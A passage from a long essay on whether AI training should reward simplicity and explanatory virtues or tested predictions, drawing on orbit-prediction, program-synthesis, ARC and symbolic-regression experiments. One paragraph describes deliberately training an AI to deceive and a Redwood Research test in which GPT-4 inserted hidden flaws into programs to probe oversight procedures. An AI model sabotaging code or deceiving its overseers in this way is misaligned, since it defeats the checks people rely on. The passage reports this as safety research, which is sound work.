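2. They trained a copy of the model on those examples and recorded its answers for other orbits.
3. They repeated this with 100 different sets and checked whether orbits that were alike in Newton's terms got similar answers.

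Often they did not, and orbits that differed greatly in Newton's terms sometimes got similar answers.

They also trained the model to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and searched for a formula that summarised its predictions, but found a different one for each of five samples. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass and did not depend on distance. They found Newton's law when they applied the same search to a comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses.

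Unknown masses don't explain the model's failure in our own solar system, where Vafa and colleagues removed the effect of mass by scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. Without this scaling, the test might have been unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the model couldn't have learned the mass from the orbit. The model also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

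Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. They trained models to predict the next move from the previous ones, and at least about 90% of the models' top-ranked moves were legal. They then trained one of these models to reconstruct the board. It often got pieces wrong, but the board it produced had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Next-move training does not reward a model for distinguishing between two boards that allow the same moves.

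### A follow-up with shorter memories

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to the bins. A transformer starts out treating neighbouring bins as unrelated, and even after training on 20 billion tokens, Vafa and colleagues' model had learned only roughly which positions were close together. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have calculated a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added random noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from accumulating. Their models predicted simplified orbits better than models that used bins, but still represented ellipses more accurately than forces.

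They then limited how many past positions the model could use. Newton's law needs only two. If r is a planet's position and Δt is a short time step, then approximately

next r = 2 × current r − previous r + Δt² × acceleration.

Suppose a planet orbits the sun in a circle of radius 1, in units where its acceleration towards the sun is 1. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). The formula gives its next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

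| Past positions available | R² for reading the force from the model's internal state | R² for reading the ellipse's dimensions | Long-range predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | More accurate |

The model that represented the force more precisely predicted less accurately, because the other model fitted an ellipse to a hundred points, which averages out the noise. A reward for accuracy on these orbits would therefore have selected Kepler's method over Newton's. Limiting the model to two positions builds in a preference for simple, local laws, and this led it to Newton's method.

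However, Liu and colleagues knew in advance that Newton's law needs two positions, whereas a developer looking for an unknown law wouldn't know how many it needs. Their measurements show that the force can be read from the model's internal state, but not that the model uses it to make predictions. They speculate that a model that had learned the law would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

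### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch has a more general objection. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that we can't change its details without ruining its account of the facts. His example of a bad explanation is the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. Another goddess with another reason to grieve would explain winter just as well. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has summer during their winter, they could easily have altered the story to fit. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for part of the year. This implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and we can't remove that implication while keeping the rest of the explanation.

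Deutsch's criterion identifies a fault in the frozen curve that AIC misses. The curve has no adjustable numbers, but the student could have frozen many other curves in the same way. There is no agreed way to count the possible variations, and the count would depend on how we describe the theory. A developer who wanted to reward theories for being hard to vary would probably have to rely on a judge.

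In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch imagines an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Given a spaceship's design, it could predict how a test flight would go. But it couldn't design the spaceship, and if it predicted a failure, we would have to work out the reason ourselves.

### Testing on new kinds of task

A defender of prediction can answer that these objections apply only to narrow tests. The orbit model was scored on the kind of orbits it had trained on. A developer could instead test it on kinds of task left out of training, such as planets with two suns or spacecraft that fire their engines. A method that fits ellipses would fail on both, while a method based on forces would need only an extra term. The reward could also cover designs, so that a model is rewarded if the spaceship it designs flies. And if a model has to commit to a prediction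 before each result, it can't save a theory like the Demeter myth by changing the details afterwards.

Vafa and colleagues' results support this reply. They found that the model lacked a law of force by testing its predictions on a new task, without judging how simple or unified its theory was. In Othello, the models whose generalisations fit the true board more closely also did better on new questions about it, such as which player had more pieces. A reward for success on many new tasks would therefore tend to favour models that represent the board.

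Finding enough of these tasks is difficult. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires someone to specify the underlying state in advance, which nobody can do for an unknown law. A task also stops being new once a model has trained on it, and a model could learn a separate trick for each one. The developer would need a steady supply of unfamiliar tasks, and would have to keep some out of training to check whether the model had learned anything general.

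Even an unlimited supply of tasks would not help with questions that have no timely test. On this view, a model's answers to most philosophical questions would receive no reward, however well they explained or unified. Van Fraassen would probably not object. In a passage that Mohammadian quotes, he dismisses as "philosophical playthings" additions to a theory that explain more without changing its observable consequences. A developer who wants help with such questions could still train a model on testable ones, but would have no direct way to check whether the skill had carried over.

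## The view that virtues should be calibrated on questions with known answers

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed using testable questions to decide how to reason about untestable ones. Developers would find out which rules of reasoning, including how much weight to put on simplicity or unification, give the most correct answers on questions they can check. They would then apply those rules to philosophy and other subjects where answers can't be checked. On this view, the value of a virtue is an empirical matter, so nobody has to settle it in advance.

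### Shulman's plan

Shulman described the idea in the interview with 80,000 Hours. It builds on constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which developers write rules in ordinary language and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. Shulman would write rules for good reasoning in the same way. For example, the rules might require a model to state its hypothesis before it looks at the data, or to check whether it would reach the same verdict if the political sides were swapped.

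Science already offers evidence that such rules can work. Shulman estimates that only about half the studies in prestigious journals replicate. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before there are results, and these studies seem to replicate about as often as their statistics imply. Researchers learned this by checking whether the studies replicated, without first agreeing on a theory of good reasoning.

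Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, because a large enough set could simply list the answer to every test question. Learning theory gives a similar reason. If developers compare every rule set that takes k bits to write, using n independent questions, the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most

2^(k+1) × e^(−2nε²).

Being 99% sure that every measurement is within 5 percentage points requires about 3,800 questions for 20-bit rule sets and about 140,000 for 1,000-bit ones. The guarantee covers only new questions from the same source.

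Bentham's Bulldog calls a version of this "the Carl plan" and considers it arguably the most promising way to get AI that can do philosophy. Developers would train several very capable AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", which could vary in how they rank the virtues, how they weigh simplicity against fit, and whether they trust intuitions about particular cases more than those about general principles. Developers would test the AIs on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the best performer or a mixture of the top performers. A mixture should reduce the damage from any one constitution's quirks, but AIs that started from the same pretrained model could still share its misconceptions.

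To test the rules, Shulman would also have developers train an AI to deceive people while obeying every rule, then strengthen the rules until honest answers passed and deceptive ones failed. He cites an early experiment by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, which had GPT-4 write programs with hidden flaws and then tested procedures for getting correct programs without letting any of the flaws through. The procedures helped but were not perfect.

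### Choosing a weight for simplicity

The plan could work like this for a single virtue:

1. Write several short constitutions that differ only in the weight they put on simplicity.
2. Train a copy of the same model to follow each one.
3. Ask every copy for predictions in several fields, and score them when the results come in.
4. Choose the weight with the best average across all the fields but one, and see how well it does in the field left out.
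5. Repeat this with each field left out in turn. If the chosen weight keeps doing well, use it on questions that nobody can check.

Suppose each copy follows the minimum description length rule but multiplies the theory's length in bits by λ, so that it prefers the theory with the lowest L(D|H) + λL(H). The table shows invented percentages of correct predictions.

| Weight on simplicity (λ) | Physics | Genetics | Economics | Average of these three | Archaeology (left out) |
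| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 62 | 66 | 58 | 62 | 60 |
| 1 | 72 | 70 | 62 | 68 | 63 |
| 5 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 65 | 49 |

The developer chooses λ = 1, which is also the best value in archaeology. A developer who had calibrated on physics alone would have chosen λ = 5 and got 49% in archaeology instead of 63%. Leaving out each of the other fields in turn also gives λ = 1. That is the best choice for genetics and economics, but in physics it does 8 points worse than λ = 5. A weight can therefore pass most of these tests and still be wrong for a particular field. Nobody knows whether philosophy is more like physics or archaeology.

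The test questions also have to be new to the model. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a model may have seen the answers to past forecasting questions in its pretraining data, and recommend testing on questions that were still open during training. Shulman suggests the harder test of whether good rules of reasoning could have predicted quantum mechanics from the data available in 1900. This is closer to the situation in philosophy, because the evidence at the time was far from decisive. But the model would have to be trained only on text written by 1900, or it could remember the answer.

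### Parsimony and local facts

Sober has argued that when parsimony is a good guide, it is because of facts about the subject, and that no general principle explains every case. In evolutionary biology, for example, suppose two related species share a trait. Either their common ancestor gained it, or each species gained it separately. Parsimony favours the first explanation because it needs only one change.

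If the trait has a 1% chance of arising on each branch of the family tree and never disappears, one gain is about 100 times as probable as two. If instead the ancestor's branch was short, with a 0.1% chance of producing the trait, and the two later branches were long, with a 20% chance each, two separate gains are about 40 times as probable as one. Both explanations are as simple as before, but the simpler one is now probably false.

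Biologists can estimate how quickly traits arise, but nobody has comparable figures for how often the simpler of two ethical theories is true, so a weight for simplicity learned in biology might not suit ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that reasoning well in verifiable fields may mostly mean fitting simple theories to data, while philosophy needs something else, but replies that the plan still gets us about as close to the right answers as we can get.

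That reply seems too quick, because developers could also adjust the rules for the ways philosophy differs from science, or include philosophical questions whose answers they are confident of. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, thinks philosophers plausibly know that logical positivism (roughly, the doctrine that a statement about the world is meaningless unless observation can test it) is false. With enough cases like this, philosophy could be the field left out. But the answers would then come from people's own philosophical judgement, which the plan was meant to avoid relying on.

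Wei Dai, who has written about philosophical reasoning, doubts that the same methods will work for both science and philosophy. Dai observes that cryptographers have to be highly intelligent and careful, yet most are not particularly good philosophers. One could answer that intelligence and careful thinking help with both, and that some people, including Dai, are good at both. Both sides rely on anecdotes. A correlation between ability in science and ability in philosophy among people would also be weak evidence about AI systems, whose abilities are less even.

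### Wrong starting points

A constitution sets out how a model should reason from what it already accepts. Suppose two models follow the same rules, but one starts out believing that an animal's pain matters morally and the other that it doesn't. Both could make their beliefs more consistent, explain many particular judgements with a few principles, and still disagree about factory farming. Their scores in physics and forecasting would give no reason to prefer either model. Bentham's Bulldog also raises this objection, noting that careful reflection may only make beliefs more coherent.

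The essay offers some grounds for optimism. Models trained on human writing pick up many human intuitions, including the judgement that pointless, intense pain is bad. They may also avoid some human errors, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because it is hard to picture. And people seem to know things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe, even though evolution selected for reproduction and not for such knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a roughly 60% chance that AIs could, in principle, answer important moral questions correctly.

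The example of the stars supports less than it seems to. We are confident that they still exist because well-tested physics gives no reason for a star to vanish when its light can no longer reach us. Calibration should work well for untestable claims that follow from a tested theory, but few claims in ethics do.

### Extending human concepts

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, raises the possibility that some philosophical questions have no objectively correct answer for a calibrated model to find. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes much of philosophy as working out how to extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. A philosopher might define knowledge as justified true belief, then consider someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock. The belief is true and justified, but it hardly seems like knowledge. The philosopher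 can change the definition or give up the intuition, and keeps adjusting both until they fit together, a result called reflective equilibrium. Parsimony can play a part in this process, but people can disagree about which way of fitting everything together is best.

Carlsmith asks whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this case, yet we may still care that an AI extends them our way. If so, teaching an AI philosophy is more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it physics. A constitution chosen for its results in physics and forecasting could lead an AI to extend "harm" or "honesty" in a way that people would reject even after long reflection. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy, and thinks getting them to do it is the harder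 problem. Tests of accuracy in other fields wouldn't show whether a model would do it.

Bentham's Bulldog has a partial answer. If moral truths depend on what we would value under certain conditions, they are facts about us, which an AI could investigate. Other questions, such as whether God exists, don't depend on our attitudes. However, asking people what they would value may not settle moral questions. Carlsmith points out that an AI might be able to tell that people's answers would depend on how it presented a question. It would then have to decide which presentation was fair, which is itself a philosophical question.

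Carlsmith also thinks philosophy is harder to calibrate than forecasting. We can't yet grade a forecast about 2050, but we can grade older and shorter-term forecasts. In ethics, we can find out whether philosophers come to agree, but not whether the view they agree on is right. Carlsmith therefore suggests collecting excellent examples of human philosophical reasoning, especially from people who had to apply a principle to a new situation. He would also let AIs reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and study the conclusions they reach.

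### Plausibility as a check

The obvious alternative to calibration is to reward answers that sound right to good judges. Bentham's Bulldog describes such a plan, in which philosophers grade AIs, the best of those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. On a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, the host Fin Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

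Dai objects to training models to be plausible at all. People who start out confused about philosophy can come to find incompatible systems highly plausible, depending on where they begin. Analytic, continental and non-Western philosophers, for instance, have reached very different conclusions. A model trained to sound plausible could lead its judges to accept any of these systems, true or not. Dai would rather train the model some other way, have independent reasons to think it is competent, and use plausibility only to detect errors.

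Suppose a model trained on forecasting concludes that nobody has ever been in pain. The conclusion is so implausible that developers should look for a fault in the model's reasoning. If they instead penalise implausible conclusions, the model may learn to produce acceptable ones without correcting the fault, which would then be harder to notice.

This distinction is a matter of degree, since people also choose training methods by how plausible they find the results, and even someone thinking alone keeps the ideas that seem good. But a developer who looks at ten finished models and rejects the strangest selects for plausibility far less strongly than one who rewards it millions of times. A thinker's judgement also improves along with the ideas it judges, whereas a model in training can become much better at persuading than its judge is at detecting errors. Shulman's plan fits Dai's advice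 fairly well, provided developers only consult the winning AI. If they turned its weights into a virtue reward for philosophical answers, the model would again be learning to score well on a rule that nobody could check in that field.

### Experiments on transfer

Recent experiments are relevant to part of the plan. Researchers trained models on questions with known answers and measured what else improved, but they didn't vary the weights on explanatory virtues.

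*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, either maths problems or open-ended requests. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences. The last column of the table shows how often another AI model preferred a copy's replies to those of a reference model, after adjusting for length.

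| Training | Maths problems solved (%) | Programming tasks solved (%) | Open-ended replies preferred (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None after pretraining | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, answers checked | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths, scored by reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Open-ended requests, scored by reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on checked maths answers greatly improved the model's programming and also improved its open-ended replies. But those replies remained far less popular than the ones from the model trained on open-ended requests. A similar model trained on 46 times as many verifiable questions, from many fields, didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3% on open-ended replies.

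These results are encouraging for transfer between verifiable fields, but they don't settle whether training transfers to philosophy. The final column measures a judge's preference, which may have little to do with truth. A model could get better at philosophy and still score badly because it wrote less agreeably. The maths results also complicate Dai's argument, since training with a reward model that had no access to the correct answers worked about as well as training with a program that checked the model's answers against them. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness. It presumably learned this from judges who could often tell good mathematics from bad, and judges of philosophy may be less reliable.

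There is better evidence for the transfer of calibration, which here means that claims a model makes with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also asks the model for its confidence q and uses the reward

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. At 20% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.04. This training improved calibration both on the kinds of question used in training and on others, while ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse.

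Training on forecasting had a similar effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on questions generated from daily news, and its calibration also improved on popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a narrower transfer. After twelve models learned to draw random samples from mathematical distributions, they gave more varied answers when asked in ordinary language for something random.

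Well-calibrated confidence would help a model do philosophy. But calibration can only be tested on questions with known answers, and the first two experiments used such questions. A model could be well calibrated on all of them and still give wrong answers about ethics with high confidence.

Xu et al. caution that rewarding a forecasting model for a single outcome can encourage it to rationalise that outcome. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that a government will fall, and it does fall. The reward favours whichever attempt gave the highest probability, even if its reasons were poor. Over many similar questions, these errors should average out, because overconfident attempts will lose more reward than they gain. With few questions, a developer could select a constitution that makes the model good at inventing reasons, and in philosophy no later event would show that those reasons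 were poor.

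## Does rewarding short programs produce programs that generalise?

If simplicity is evidence of truth, a system that prefers short programs should find ones that also work on new cases. If only tested predictions deserve a reward, preferring short programs should help only by preventing overfitting or speeding up the search, and rewarding success on new cases should work at least as well.

### Many programs fit a few examples

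In program synthesis, a system writes a program from a description of what the program should do, often a few inputs with the correct outputs. For example, given that "Alan Turing" becomes "A.T.", it might have to abbreviate "Grace Hopper". A program that takes the first letter of each word fits the example, but so does one that prints "A.T." whatever the input. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so the system needs a way to choose among them.

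Programs are a convenient test of simplicity rewards because we can measure their length exactly and run them on new inputs. Choosing the shortest program that fits the examples finds one that generalises only if there are enough examples. Suppose a program that extracts the initials from any name is 100 bits long, and a lookup table needs 40 bits for every example. The table is shorter with two examples (80 bits) but longer with three (120 bits).

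### DreamCoder's library

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that writes programs in a language it keeps extending. DreamCoder starts with a few basic functions and stores useful pieces of its own programs in a library. It repeats three phases:

1. For each task x, it searches for the program ρ with the highest P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L), where L is the library. If the task has exact answers, the first factor is 1 for a program that gets every example right and 0 for any other. The second factor is higher for programs that are short when written with the library's functions.
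2. It rewrites its successful programs in equivalent forms and looks for the library that minimises the bits for the library plus the bits for all the programs written with it.
3. It trains a neural network to guess which functions a task needs, using solved tasks and random programs built from the library.

Suppose ten programs contain the same 60-bit fragment, which takes up 600 bits in total. Storing it once in the library takes 60 bits, and if each program can refer to it in 6 bits, the ten references take another 60, so the total falls from 600 bits to 120. Moving a fragment that appears in only one program would raise the total from 60 bits to 66, so DreamCoder would leave it where it was. The objective therefore rewards a kind of unification, much like Kitcher's preference for deriving many conclusions from few patterns of argument.

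Shared fragments can be hard to spot. DreamCoder's first programs for doubling every number in a list and for subtracting one from every number had no useful piece in common. There were about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite them, and some revealed a shared function, the widely used "map", which applies any given operation to each item in a list.

With its library, DreamCoder could sort a list of numbers in five function calls, and it found this program in less than ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. Length matters so much because the possibilities multiply with each call. Choosing among 20 functions at each of five calls gives 3.2 million possibilities, while choosing among ten at each of 32 calls gives 10³². Each list task came with 15 examples, which probably ruled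 out most wrong programs, so the preference for short programs may have helped mainly by making the right program easier to find, as we would expect if the prediction view is right.

Given ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Learning had given it both a larger library and a trained network, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Ellis and colleagues therefore tested versions that lacked one or the other, and the full system solved the most new tasks in every field. It solved nearly all the new tasks in drawing pictures and building block towers, where no alternative solved more than 60%.

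The DreamCoder paper also tested versions that stored whole solutions in the library without compressing them. These versions solved fewer new tasks than the full DreamCoder system, which is the best evidence here for a simplicity term. Both could reuse earlier work, but only DreamCoder broke it into pieces that shortened many programs.

DreamCoder also learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. It formed a general inverse-square law and used it for both gravity and the force between electric charges. This is a good example of unification, but the laws came from students' revision sheets, so physicists had already chosen quantities that make the common pattern easy to express.

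### Puzzles solved by compression

ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids connected by a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) calculates description lengths for one of these puzzles.

| Model of the puzzle | Bits for the model | Bits for the grids given the model | Total |
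| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial model | 17.9 | 12,359.0 | 12,376.9 |
| Solution | 127.4 | 1,711.3 | 1,838.7 |

The solution is about seven times as long as the initial model but reduces the total description length by 85%. The rule and the input grids determine the output grids, so the outputs take no further bits. The calculation counts each example ten times, which reduces the relative weight of the model's length to a tenth. The solution would still have the shorter total without this weighting, but the weighting could change the result of a closer comparison.

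Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used the same principle to train a neural network. Their system, CompressARC, starts each puzzle with an untrained network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone, with the answer missing. The network turns a code z into a full set of grids, and training minimises

bits for z + bits needed to correct the known grids.

This sum doesn't depend directly on the missing grid. The network fills in the grid using whatever z and the network's parameters have come to represent, and CompressARC submits the network's most frequent outputs. In one puzzle, the solver had to colour boxes according to which side of the grid they were on. By the end of training, z consisted mainly of the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching directions to colours, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

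CompressARC solved 20% of the 400 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the 400 easier training puzzles, with two guesses and about 20 minutes per puzzle. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75% of the evaluation set. The benchmark is no longer hard for leading models, as OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a similar set in December 2024. But it is remarkable that CompressARC solved any puzzles with so little data.

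It is harder to say how much of this success came from compression, because the standard network differed from CompressARC in its design as well as its loss. Liao and Gu built their network so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours made no difference, and they used the training puzzles to decide which operations to include. They believe individual layers supply particular abilities. For instance, CompressARC can crop a picture or join dots with lines, but it can't count or rotate a shape. An earlier program that searched through possible rules by brute force, without a neural network, solved 40% of a different set of ARC puzzles.

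CompressARC's loss also leaves out the bits needed to store the network's parameters, which Liao and Gu admit is "somewhat reckless". In one puzzle, a large amount of information disappeared from z between training steps 600 and 1,000, although the answer stayed the same. They think the parameters had memorised this information, which made the measured description shorter because the loss doesn't count the parameters.

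### The Neural Theorizer's length penalty

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, used a simplicity term to choose how many steps an explanation should have. Their Neural Theorizer sees pairs of observations, one from before an unknown change and one from after it. It learns a set of basic operations and explains each change as a sequence of them. After k steps, it compares its result with the second observation, and it chooses the k that minimises

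λᵏ × error after k steps.

Suppose λ is 1.1 and the error is 0.100 after two steps and 0.095 after three. The scores are 1.21 × 0.100 = 0.121 and 1.331 × 0.095 ≈ 0.126, so the two-step program is preferred because its score is lower. A third step would have to reduce the error by more than 9% to lower the score. If λ were 1.05, the required reduction would be just under 5%, and the three-step program would have a slightly lower score.

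Baek and colleagues test whether a program captures the change by having the system infer the program from one pair of observations and apply it to a new starting observation. In one experiment, an object moves up, down, left or right on a grid. The training programs had up to three moves and covered only about a third of the possible combinations. They never included a move left, right or down on its own. The table shows how often the inferred program gave the right result on the new grid.

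| System | Combinations seen in training (%) | New combinations (%) | Programs of 4–8 moves (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One discrete code for each whole change | 98.3 | 0 | 0 |
| One continuous code for each whole change | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural Theorizer | 91.1 | 93.3 | 84.5 |

The system with continuous codes reproduced 97.5% of the changes it had trained on, but its codes were useless on a new grid, apparently because they encoded the answer instead of the change. The Neural Theorizer's success on longer programs shows that it had learned moves it could recombine. Its lead was smaller in an image-editing experiment, where its average pixel error on new combinations was 0.12, compared with 0.16 to 0.17 for the other systems.

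Baek and colleagues then varied λ in the grid experiment, giving the system room for 36 basic operations although it needed only four.

| λ | Basic moves reproduced (%) | New combinations (%) | Longer programs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard setting | 100 | 97.6 | 93.0 |
| 1.2 | 21.3 | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 95.6 | 74.8 |

A strong penalty on length ruined generalisation, while a setting that favoured longer programs did much less damage. λ was normally 0.95 in this experiment, although the rule for choosing k is supposed to use a value above 1. At 0.95, the rule can choose an extra step even if it increases the error by up to 5%. In the other experiments, λ stayed between 0.95 and 1.05. The Neural Theorizer therefore generalised well with hardly any penalty on length, and sometimes with a small bonus for longer programs.

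The strong penalty probably failed because it counted steps and ignored the size of the vocabulary. With λ at 1.2, the system learned operations such as "right and then down", which explained a common change in one step but were less useful for building new ones. A full description length would also count the extra operations, as DreamCoder's objective does. Choosing three moves from a vocabulary of four takes 6 bits, while choosing one operation from 36 takes 5.2. The combined operation saves less than a bit per program, but the system has to define up to 32 more operations.

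Baek and colleagues found that a different constraint was essential. They require every intermediate state to correspond to a valid observation, so that each step leads to a grid that could exist. When they removed this requirement, every score fell to zero.

### Gains from more search

In another experiment, Baek and colleagues used multiplication by 2, 3, 5 and 7. They trained the system on programs of up to three steps, then asked it to explain changes that needed four to six, such as 73 becoming 273,750. With about two-thirds of the short combinations in training, its programs worked on new numbers only 1.9% of the time. This rose to 69.6% when the system sampled 1,024 programs for each problem, discarded those that failed on the given pair, and chose the most common of the rest. Sampling took nearly 180 times as long but didn't change the trained system, which had already learned the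 right operations and needed more attempts to combine them.

The benefit of extra search is easy to mistake for the benefit of a good library. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that uses a language model to prove theorems and stores lemmas, small results that later proofs can use, and reports that the growing library helped the model solve more problems. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined the published records and found that the system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only one appeared word for word in more than one final proof. That lemma appeared in two.

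They found much the same with TroVE, which writes Python functions to solve maths problems. Across 3,201 questions, it kept 15 functions and successfully reused two of them, in three solutions altogether. When they stopped it from using its library and used those attempts for new solutions instead, its accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. They attribute TroVE's original gains to sampling many answers and taking a vote, and LEGO-Prover's largely to the model correcting its own failed attempts.

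In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si compared LEGO-Prover with a simpler method that asks a model to turn an informal proof directly into a formal one. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of the problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. With equal computation, the figures were 23.8% and 23.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. They also looked for signs that the model had adapted lemmas for more than one proof, and found none.

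These findings are compatible with DreamCoder's results, because LEGO-Prover adds a lemma once it has proved it, whether or not the lemma shortens anything else. DreamCoder's objective would have excluded nearly all of those 20,000 lemmas, because storing something for a single use adds more length than it removes. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that the maths problems were too varied for reuse to help much, especially since Python's standard libraries already cover much of what the problems share. Still, a developer who sees a library grow and scores rise can't conclude that the library caused the improvement. To find out, they have to check whether the system reuses what it stores, and compare it with a simpler system given the same amount of computation.

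### Gains from a well-chosen language

The language a system writes programs in can matter as much as its preference for short ones. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models byte sequences and asked for the shortest program that prints each one. Some sequences came from recorded speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA. Others were synthetic, generated by random programs in a small language the team had designed, with functions for counting, repeating and interleaving numbers. The team also trained a model, SeqCoder, on a million synthetic sequences paired with the programs that generated them.

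The table gives the percentage of sequences for which each model wrote a correct program, and the length of those programs relative to the output of gzip, a common compression tool. A relative length above 1 means that gzip's output was shorter.

| Model | Real data: correct (%) | Real data: relative length | Synthetic data: correct (%) | Synthetic data: relative length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
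| Llama 3.1 405B | 7–36 | 1.6–3.2 | 33 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36–84 | 1.3–1.9 | 45 | 1.7 |
| SeqCoder (8 billion parameters) | 0.1 or less | – | 92.5 | 0.56 |

Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of correct programs that the two general models wrote for real data, and more than 95% merely repeated the input. These lookup tables would have earned a reward based only on correct output, but a length term would have penalised them. The general models date from 2024, and current ones would presumably do much better.

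SeqCoder's results are more informative about the choice of language. It compressed the synthetic data far better than gzip did, but it almost never wrote a correct program for the real sequences. These were 128 bytes long, while the synthetic ones averaged about 76, so length explains part of the difference. But even on real audio sequences of 64 bytes, a smaller version of SeqCoder was right less than 9% of the time. Its language suited the patterns in the synthetic data, which was all it had been trained on. Part of SeqCoder's advantage in compression also comes from how Yoran and colleagues measured program length. They used a code designed for SeqCoder's language, but measured the other models' Python programs by compressing them with gzip, which suits short programs poorly. The test also requires each program only to reproduce its own sequence, so even a perfect score wouldn't show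 that short programs generalise.

Yang and colleagues separate language from simplicity more cleanly by comparing models that read all their earlier working with models that see only the current subproblem. In their analysis, both learners choose the shortest rule that fits the same training runs, measure length in the same way, and differ only in what their rules can read. On new problems like those in training, the restriction gives at most a modest advantage, because the less restricted learner can express the same rule with little extra length. But Yang and colleagues prove that the less restricted learner can be perfect on complete runs and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone, because its shortest rule reads the answer from the surrounding text.

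Both learners preferred short rules equally, so that preference can't explain why one generalised better. It did so because the designers knew that the surrounding text was irrelevant and kept its rules from using it. Liao and Gu similarly knew that rotating a puzzle doesn't change its rule. A developer who wants a model to find theories in an unfamiliar field may not know what to rule out, and a simplicity reward will then favour any shortcut that the language can express briefly.

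## Does a simplicity term help machines find laws of nature?

The model trained to predict planetary orbits ended up with no single law of force. A program that searches only among formulas can't fail in quite that way. Most such programs are designed to favor short formulas, so they are a good test of whether favoring simplicity helps machines find laws of nature.

### Formulas that keep growing

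Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a table of measurements. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula someone has already chosen, while symbolic regression also chooses the operations. Programs usually store a formula as a tree and measure its complexity by counting the nodes, one for each operation, variable or number. The formula for kinetic energy, m × v × v / 2, has seven nodes. Many programs imitate evolution. They start with random formulas, discard those that fit badly, and make new ones by changing a node or swapping branches between two formulas.

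If a program judges formulas only by fit, they keep growing. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, points out that a polynomial with N adjustable numbers can pass exactly through N points. Even a useless term does no harm to the fit, because the program can set it close to zero. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, give a striking example from a search for the law of the universe's expansion. The formula that best fitted 1,590 exploding stars was

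H² = (1788.46 + 1/(1.87 − x))^(1.15^x),

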